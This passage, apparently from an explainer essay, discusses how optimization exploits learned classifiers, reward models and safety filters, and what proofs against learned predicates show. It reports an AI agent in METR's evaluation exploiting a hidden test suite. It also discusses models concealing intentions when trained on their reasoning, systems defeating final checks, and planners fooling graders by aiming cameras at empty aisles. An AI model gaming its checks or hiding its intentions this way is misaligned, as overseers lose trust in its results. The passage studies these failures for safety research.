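On ordinary text, the repair made no measurable difference. Among about 100,000 fresh samples, 2,447 were injurious, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. The original classifier already missed so few because Ziegler and colleagues had set a very strict threshold, blocking anything with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%. This also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but people rated the remaining text about as good as unfiltered text.

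Redwood Research later judged the project more harshly in dmz's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. With about 40 minutes of work, a researcher had found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave that sentence a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. Redwood also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks. If so, the doubled search time overstates how much better the classifier had become at detecting injuries.

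### Labels and coverage

Each version of the loop needs correct labels for the new points and a set of inputs for the search to cover.

| Loop | Source of the label | Inputs the search covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | The original image, assuming a small change keeps its label | Images within ε of a training image |
| Dreossi and colleagues | The renderer | Pictures that 14 numbers can describe |
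| Bukharin and colleagues | A second reward model | Answers that the attacking model learns to write |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Contractors | Texts that contractors think of, with or without the tool |

Labels that are easy to obtain tend to restrict the search. The label of an original image carries over only to nearby images, and a renderer without wet floors can't produce the reflections that confused the forklift's detector. A second reward model covers more inputs, but it misses any flaw that both models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which also limits ensembles. Disagreement between their two models was a good guide to quality on attacks (a correlation of −0.70) but not on ordinary answers (−0.05).

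People can label almost anything, but labeling gets harder as the predicate improves. The contractors' examples were often borderline, especially against the more robust classifiers. One implied an injury from the previous day without stating it. If a search moves toward cases that people disagree about, some of the examples it finds won't have a settled label. People can also be fooled, as they were by the robot that held its gripper in front of the object.

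Coverage matters even when every label is right. Reznik and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand small changes to an image and searched the inputs of an image generator. For each pair of classifiers, they looked for pictures that one confidently labeled a lion, for example, and the other a race car. The search used only the classifiers' scores and tried at most 11,000 pictures per run. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the resulting 1,008 pictures.

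Each classifier agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because the two classifiers disagreed on every picture and exactly one of them matched any given answer. Seventeen other robust classifiers that the search had not targeted give better evidence. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time, so robustness to small changes had not made these networks categorize pictures as people do.

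### Converging or moving the errors

Retraining also gives the predicate a new highest-scoring input, which nobody has inspected. Suppose the input that the warehouse's camera model scores highest, x₁, shows a crouching worker. The engineers label it "not clear" and retrain. The new model classifies x₁ as not clear, but its highest-scoring input is now x₂, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the walkway in x₂ is clear.

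In a simple model, whether repair ever removes all of a predicate's false accepts depends on how many new ones each repair creates. Suppose the false accepts form K separate regions, and each repair removes one region and creates r new ones on average. If r is below 1, the loop finishes after about K/(1 − r) rounds. Otherwise, the expected number of rounds is infinite. With 20 regions, the loop takes about 40 rounds if r = 0.5 and 400 if r = 0.95.

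Engineers can roughly estimate *a* by testing each new failure on the version from before the last repair. If the failure also fools that version, the repair didn't create it. Ziegler and colleagues ran such a test and found that attacks on their final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of the remaining errors therefore predated the repairs, which suggests a small *a* and a large *K*.

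People in AI alignment disagree about what to expect from the loop. Optimists point to experiments, several of which Reznik and colleagues cite, in which images optimized against robust networks also changed what people saw. They think a robust model's remaining mistakes increasingly resemble human ones, and that better training may remove most of the rest. Skeptics reply that adversarial training only makes a model discount particular features, without fixing the underlying problem. They add that it requires a list of allowed attacks and a source of correct labels, and that neither exists when a powerful optimizer may do anything.

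The skeptics' point about labels and allowed attacks seems right for open-ended search. It is much weaker where engineers can describe the inputs and a simulator can label them, as in Dreossi and colleagues' case. Even there, failures became rarer, but the detector still had some after every round.

### A search ten times as large

A natural measure of a predicate's strength is how long it withstands a search. Suppose the warehouse has repaired its camera model several times. Testers now draw 10,000 random pictures of blocked walkways from a renderer, and the model correctly rejects every one. The testers want to know whether a search of 100,000 pictures would find a false accept.

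The testers can be 95% confident that the false-accept rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the larger search would find about 30 false accepts, so the test doesn't rule out dozens. The probability that the larger search finds at least one depends on what the testers believed beforehand. If they considered all rates from 0 to 100% equally likely, the probability is about 91%. If they considered each power of ten down to one in a trillion equally likely, it is about 13%.

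Testers who have records from several rounds can do a little better. In Dreossi and colleagues' experiment, the search time roughly doubled with each repair. If that trend continued, withstanding a search ten times as long would take three or four more repairs. The contractors' times allow a similar comparison. If the time per failure doubles, an attacker needs two days to find as many failures as one day produced before.

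These extrapolations hold only for the same kind of search. The contractors' tool helped about as much as multiplying their working hours by 1.6. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiment with a gold model, ordinary over-optimization succeeded on about 8% of prompts, while their own attack succeeded on 99%. Running the weaker search ten times as long might never have found what the stronger one did. Results from gradient attacks within a small ε may be easier to extrapolate, since Mądry and colleagues found no outliers in 100,000 restarts. Results from training a policy are harder to extrapolate, because the true score can be rising at one budget and falling at ten times that budget.

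Testers can draw much stronger conclusions about searches smaller than their own, because picking the best of N random pictures multiplies the risk of a false accept by at most N. If the warehouse's optimizer picks the best of 100 random pictures, a test with no false accepts on 6,000 pictures from the same renderer shows, with 95% confidence, that the optimizer's risk of a false accept is below 5%. The testers have to repeat the test after every repair.

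## What a proof against a learned predicate shows

A proof covers every input in a stated set, even when the set is too large to search. Suppose the warehouse robot moves under a trained controller, and the engineers prove that it enters the walkway only when the camera model classifies the walkway as clear. The specification that a proof shows a system satisfies is its verification target, and this target contains a learned predicate. No test on the covered inputs will find a run that violates the target. But the engineers wanted the robot to enter only when the walkway is clear, and it could still enter when the camera model misses a worker crouching there.

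Let R be the set of all situations in which the robot can enter the walkway. The proof establishes that

s(x) ≥ τ for every x in R,

whereas the intent requires that

I(x) = 1 for every x in R.

If the proof holds, the robot can violate the intent only through a false accept in R. The camera model scores every remaining failure as a success, so running the verifier again won't find any of them.

### The argument and its objections

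The argument against relying on such a proof has five steps:

1. A proof that a system satisfies a learned predicate concerns the predicate.
2. The predicate and the intent differ on some inputs that the system can reach.
3. Making a system that passes, by training, by synthesis or by retrying until the check succeeds, optimizes against the predicate.
4. Optimization favors inputs on which the predicate and the intent differ.
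5. Passing is therefore weaker evidence for the intent than the predicate's test accuracy suggests.

Every proof concerns some formal statement, which can leave out something that matters even when no predicate is learned. A proof about the light beam does not cover the plank on the floor, but people can foresee that by reading the rule. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates verifying that a system meets its specification from validating that the specified properties are desirable. A learned predicate makes validation much harder, and a verifier does not help with it.

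The warehouse could also shrink R until the camera model makes no mistakes in it, for example by fixing the lamps and allowing only certain crates. This works completely if R is small enough. If the walkway could hold only one object at a time, of one of 25 kinds and in one of 40 marked places, people could label a photograph of each of the 1,000 combinations. They would then hardly need a learned predicate, because they could look up the answer in a list. Real floors vary continuously, so engineers can only sample them. A sample can show that false accepts are rare, but it can't show that R contains none, which must be true to conclude from the proof that the system does what was intended.

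The restriction also becomes an assumption of the proof, and a delivery of grey crates can violate that assumption. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper on equipping AI systems with proofs of safety, suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup when the assumptions fail.

Developers can avoid optimizing against the predicate by withholding it from training and using it only for the final check. Similarly, OpenAI does not train against the reasoning that its models write before they answer. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, credits OpenAI for this because such training would push models to conceal their intentions.

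Keeping a check out of the optimization process is hard, though. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, predicts that when an expensive system fails one check, laboratories will adjust the training and try again rather than abandon the system. Program synthesis can't withhold the specification, because it uses the specification to construct the program. Even a withheld predicate probably shares errors with the training reward if both learned from the same labels.

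Optimization favors errors only when they are the easiest route to a high score. Otherwise it can still serve the intent, as it did with the strong prior in Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance experiments and with independent, light-tailed errors in best-of-1,000 selection. But those gains are averages, and some of the selected candidates still failed the intent. A proof covers every situation in R, so knowing that optimization usually helps isn't enough to extend the proof from the predicate to the intent.

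The conclusion is comparative, and a pass can still be good evidence. Engineers measure the predicate's test accuracy on inputs that were not selected for their scores, and how far that accuracy misleads them depends on how the system that passed was made.

### What each error does to a proof

Suppose the controller sends the robot into a clear walkway while a lamp's reflection on the wet floor pushes the camera model's score below τ. The robot's move was correct, but this false reject is a counterexample. One such situation in R is enough to make the proof fail, however rare it is. The verifier counts a false accept in R as satisfying the target, so the proof can succeed when it should fail.

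The engineers can therefore notice more easily when a proof wrongly fails than when it wrongly succeeds. A failed proof usually comes with a counterexample that they can recognize as spurious, but a wrongly successful proof gives them no example to check.

To make a proof succeed despite a spurious counterexample, engineers can lower the threshold, exclude wet floors from R, or retrain the camera model to accept the reflection. Lowering the threshold corrects some false rejects but also creates some false accepts. A controller that consults the camera model before every entry avoids false rejects altogether. It satisfies the target by construction, so the robot is exactly as safe as the camera model and the proof adds no evidence.

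Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient for safety without being necessary. A very high threshold is one example. It produces fewer false accepts but more failed proofs. A robot can also satisfy it by never entering the walkway, so the specification must separately require the robot to get its work done.

A detector's false accepts and misses have the opposite effects on a proof when the predicate is a condition instead of a goal. In the stop-sign specification of Xie and colleagues, a false accept by the sign detector can make the proof fail needlessly. If the detector misses a real sign, the requirement does not apply to that image, so the proof can succeed even if the car drives past the sign.

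### Four systems that pass the same check

A pass is strong evidence if controllers that fail the intent rarely pass. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | meets the intent) / P(pass | fails the intent).

Suppose the proof succeeds for 90% of the controllers that meet the intent and fails for the rest because of false rejects. Suppose it also succeeds for 2% of the controllers that don't meet the intent when nobody has optimized against the camera model. A successful proof then multiplies the odds that a controller meets the intent by 45. The table applies the formula to controllers with different histories. Its inputs are invented, and engineers would have to measure the real ones.

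| History of the controller | Meets the intent, before the check | Passes if it meets the intent | Passes if it fails the intent | Meets the intent, after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never optimized against the predicate | 50% | 90% | 2% | 98% |
| Trained on a copy of the predicate | 80% | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Redrawn until it passes, easy task | 50% | 90% | 2% | 98% |
| Redrawn until it passes, hard task | 1% | 90% | 2% | 31% |
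| Predicate revised after each failed proof | 50% | 99% | 10% | 91% |

The predicate's test accuracy is a fair guide to its reliability on a controller that nobody optimized against it, provided the engineers measured that accuracy on similar controllers. Gleave considers a one-off final check among the less worrying uses of a vulnerable model, because the system under test gets no training signal for fooling the model. He cautions that capable systems with long-term goals could expect such a check and try to defeat it, though they would have to do so without trial and error and with little knowledge of the check.

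In the table, training on a copy of the predicate raises the share of controllers that meet the intent from 50% to 80%, since training against a predicate often serves the intent. But it also teaches the bad controllers to pass, so a pass multiplies the odds that a controller meets the intent by only 1.5. A buyer without access to the check would be right to prefer the trained controller, though a proof that it passes would add almost no further evidence. The multiplier can even fall below 1. In the reaching task of Tien and colleagues, the policy that rarely reached the target scored much higher on the learned reward than the policy that usually did. A threshold set between their scores would have passed only the worse policy.

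If the copy is a separately trained model, some of the exploits won't transfer. Gleave's essay describes how his group trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The adversary used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 97% of its games. It won only about 3% against two other strong Go programs that it hadn't trained against. A Go program is not a predicate, but the gap indicates how much less effective an attack is without access to the target. This disadvantage may be temporary, because a Go player in the group adapted the strategy after a few games of trial and error and then frequently beat one of the other programs.

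If every attempt is an independent draw, a controller that passes the check after many retries is as likely to meet the intent as one that passes on the first attempt. That is why the easy task gives 98% again. On the hard task, only one draft in a hundred meets the intent, and only 31% of the drafts that pass do; the rest are false accepts. A pass takes 35 attempts on average, and the density-ratio bound allows false accepts to grow by the same factor. Someone who sees only the finished proof can't tell the two cases apart without also knowing the number of attempts.

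Independent attempts are also a mild form of optimization against the predicate. If the generator receives each counterexample and adjusts its next draft, retrying becomes a form of training. Capable agents in 2026 evaluations went further and exploited the scorers of their tasks. In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent packed exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. However, the test suite and the hidden code containing the expected answer that METR describes are ordinary programs, not learned predicates.

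How careful it is to revise the predicate after each failure depends on which failures people look at. If they revise it only after failed proofs, they see false rejects but no false accepts. Each revision makes the camera model more permissive, so in the table, good controllers pass more often and bad ones pass five times as often. In the worst case, the engineers keep one controller and revise the camera model until that controller passes, which means they are searching for a predicate that it satisfies.

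The same procedure improves the evidence if the failures come from a source other than the proof, such as staff who inspect the walkway after runs the model passed. The engineers still have to repeat the proof for each new version of the model. If they also retrain the controller against the new version, the model's errors may move to different inputs, as they did when Dreossi and colleagues repaired their car detector.

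### Safety filters built on a learned failure classifier

The closest existing case to a proof against a learned predicate comes from robotics, where a safety filter runs alongside any controller and overrides it just before a failure becomes unavoidable. In the classical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, engineers write down the equations of motion and the failure states. An algorithm then computes every state from which no sequence of actions can prevent failure. If the equations are right, a robot outside this unsafe set can always stay safe.

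Nobody can write down equations for sweets spilling out of a bag, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned both ingredients from data. A world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labeled images, is negative when the state looks like a failure. Leaving out a discount factor and the averaging over random outcomes, the safety value of a state is

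V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) ),

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is the worst classifier score that the robot will meet if it always acts as safely as it can. Suppose nothing has spilled and ℓ is 3. Pulling the bag up leads to a state with value −1, and setting it down leads to one with value 2. The best action gives 2, so V is the smaller of 3 and 2. If every action led to a negative value, V would be negative before anything had spilled. At run time, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and lets it through if the value stays above a small margin. Otherwise it substitutes the safest action it knows.

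The "safe" verdict here is a learned predicate, and maximizing over actions optimizes against it. Reinforcement learning does this entirely inside the world model's predictions.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car steering around a round obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. The filter misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. About 22% of states were unsafe, so it missed roughly one in 70 of those. The learned controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting positions where an exact controller avoids it. In a simulated grasping task, the filter cut the share of runs in which the robot knocked over a neighboring block from 36% to 20%. On a real arm with an open bag of Skittles, a badly trained policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle.

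The same filter handled Skittles bags in other colors, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Those bags are stiffer, and the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. Missing data could also produce the opposite error, as when the simulated car's training data contained no right turns and the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could have saved the car.

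*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows more clearly how the optimization can exploit such gaps. A simulated car has to avoid two regions, and the training data never show it entering one of them. When the world model predicts a drive into that region, the predicted car jumps to a safe place elsewhere. A search for safe actions can then count driving into the region as safe, even though the classifier may be right about every predicted state it receives, like the camera model that correctly judges a photograph of the wrong aisle.

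Their remedy treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next state, and the amount by which they disagree gives an uncertainty u. The filter replaces the classifier's score with

min( ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) ),

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. With ε = 0.5, κ = 1 and u = 0.9, a state that the classifier scores at 2 receives −0.4 and counts as a failure.

The filter's ability to recognize unsafe states depends heavily on its threshold. In a test where the training data contained only safe drives, the filter recognized 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones at the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the figure for unsafe states to 43%. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on recorded runs, which guarantees a limit on how often the filter flags familiar behavior as unfamiliar, a kind of false reject. The guarantee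 doesn't limit how many dangerous predictions stay below the threshold.

They compared filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, from 1,000 random starts:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Earlier filter, without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter with uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
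| Variant that also counts ordinary noise as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last row is the conservative specification in practice. It has the fewest failures, and more than a quarter of its runs never finish.

With their filter, one run in five still ended in failure, even though the task policy had not trained against the filter. A policy trained against it would probably have learned to propose the actions it wrongly allows. Both groups say they offer no formal guarantee for the whole system. Nakamura and colleagues add that even an exact solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

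### Positions on learned specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues still want developers of high-risk AI to supply such guarantees. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee holds relative to the world model and the specification. They rank kinds of specification from 0 (none) to 7 (everything people might want, in all contexts). Level 4 is a logical formula in which neural networks stand for concepts that are hard to define, so their proposal explicitly includes learned predicates.

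They also raise Goodhart's law as an objection to their own approach, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for a system that plans well. They regard learned reward functions as far from reliable enough, because the data usually don't determine the reward uniquely and nobody can interpret the learned function.

One proposed answer is that a system should be able to satisfy the specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimize further. This helps a developer who samples candidates until one passes, but a gradient search can still cross the threshold at a candidate that the predicate wrongly accepts.

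Another answer is to state the requirement for the whole system. Engineers can define "the car doesn't collide" even when they can't define correct object detection, so the property they verify doesn't have to include the learned predicate. This doesn't help with requirements that have no formula, such as "the gripper holds the cup".

Their treatment of errors in the world model assumes that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should then satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, which is 90% for ε = 0.1% and n = 100. But ε must hold for the policy that is finally used, and optimization can raise the error rate. If ε is measured on ordinary driving and the planner favors routes on which the model errs, as with the car that jumps out of the danger zone, the real rate could be 2% per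 step, and the bound falls to 13%.

Gleave instead assumes that the learned parts will fail. He calls the model under development the main system and the models that train or check it helpers, so the learned predicate in a proof is a helper. He rates the risk of exploitation as high when the helper supplies the reward, and as low to medium when it only audits or when the main system imitates demonstrations. These ratings are subjective, as are his probabilities that adversarial robustness is solved before transformative AI (20%), afterwards (45%) or never (35%). He thinks that correcting the helper during training can work if people notice an exploit in time. Because robustness research has progressed slowly, he is more hopeful about alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable helpers.

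Other alignment researchers reject any design that needs a grader robust to optimization. They object to agents whose goal is a high grade. If a planner looks for the plan that the camera model will rate most highly, then as it gets better at planning, it considers more ways to mislead the model, and turning the camera toward an empty aisle gets a high rating. They argue that an easier goal doesn't help, because a grader for something as simple as planting flowers also has inputs that fool it. They would rather build an agent that wants clear walkways and treats the camera model's output as evidence. Such an agent has no reason to look for plans that fool the model. They don't object to using a grader during training to instill that goal.

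Critics reply that developers never need a grader that withstands unlimited optimization. They can optimize a little, collect fresh human labels, and repeat, so a vulnerable grader mainly means they need more labels. Another reply is that an agent with its own goals still has to evaluate its plans, and a search over plans could exploit errors in that evaluation too. Defenders answer that a sensible agent would avoid fooling itself, but what the developers consider an error might look to the agent like a clever idea.

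The reply about fresh labels seems right for systems that people can observe and correct between rounds, and several of the experiments with reward models and success classifiers support it. It is less reassuring for a proof, because people want a proof so that they can stop checking. The disagreement about goals also matters for proofs, because a planner whose goal is clear walkways and one whose goal is high grades could both satisfy the same verification target. The proof would be valid for either, so developers would need other evidence to tell which one they had built, such as how they trained the planner and what it does when the camera is wrong.
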